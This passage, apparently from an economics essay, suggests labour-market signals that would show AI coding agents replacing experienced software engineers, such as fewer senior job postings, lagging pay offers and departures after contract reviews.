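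If agents begin to replace engineers in specifying and checking software, the effect would show up first in the hiring of experienced engineers. Exposed firms should start to advertise fewer senior jobs, as they already have with junior jobs, and Borri and colleagues' method could detect this within months. A second sign would be pay offers to senior engineers falling behind those for people with the same experience in similar office jobs. That would suggest the engineers' judgement was no longer scarce.

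Raymond and Dillon point out that AI companies sell most new tools through contracts with scheduled reviews, so anyone with access to the records could repeat their study for coding agents. If more experienced engineers left soon after their employer's review, that would be the clearest evidence yet that AI is replacing programmers who already have jobs. At Anthropic, the equivalent sign would be a fall in the total number of engineers, not just in the junior share, while revenue was still growing.
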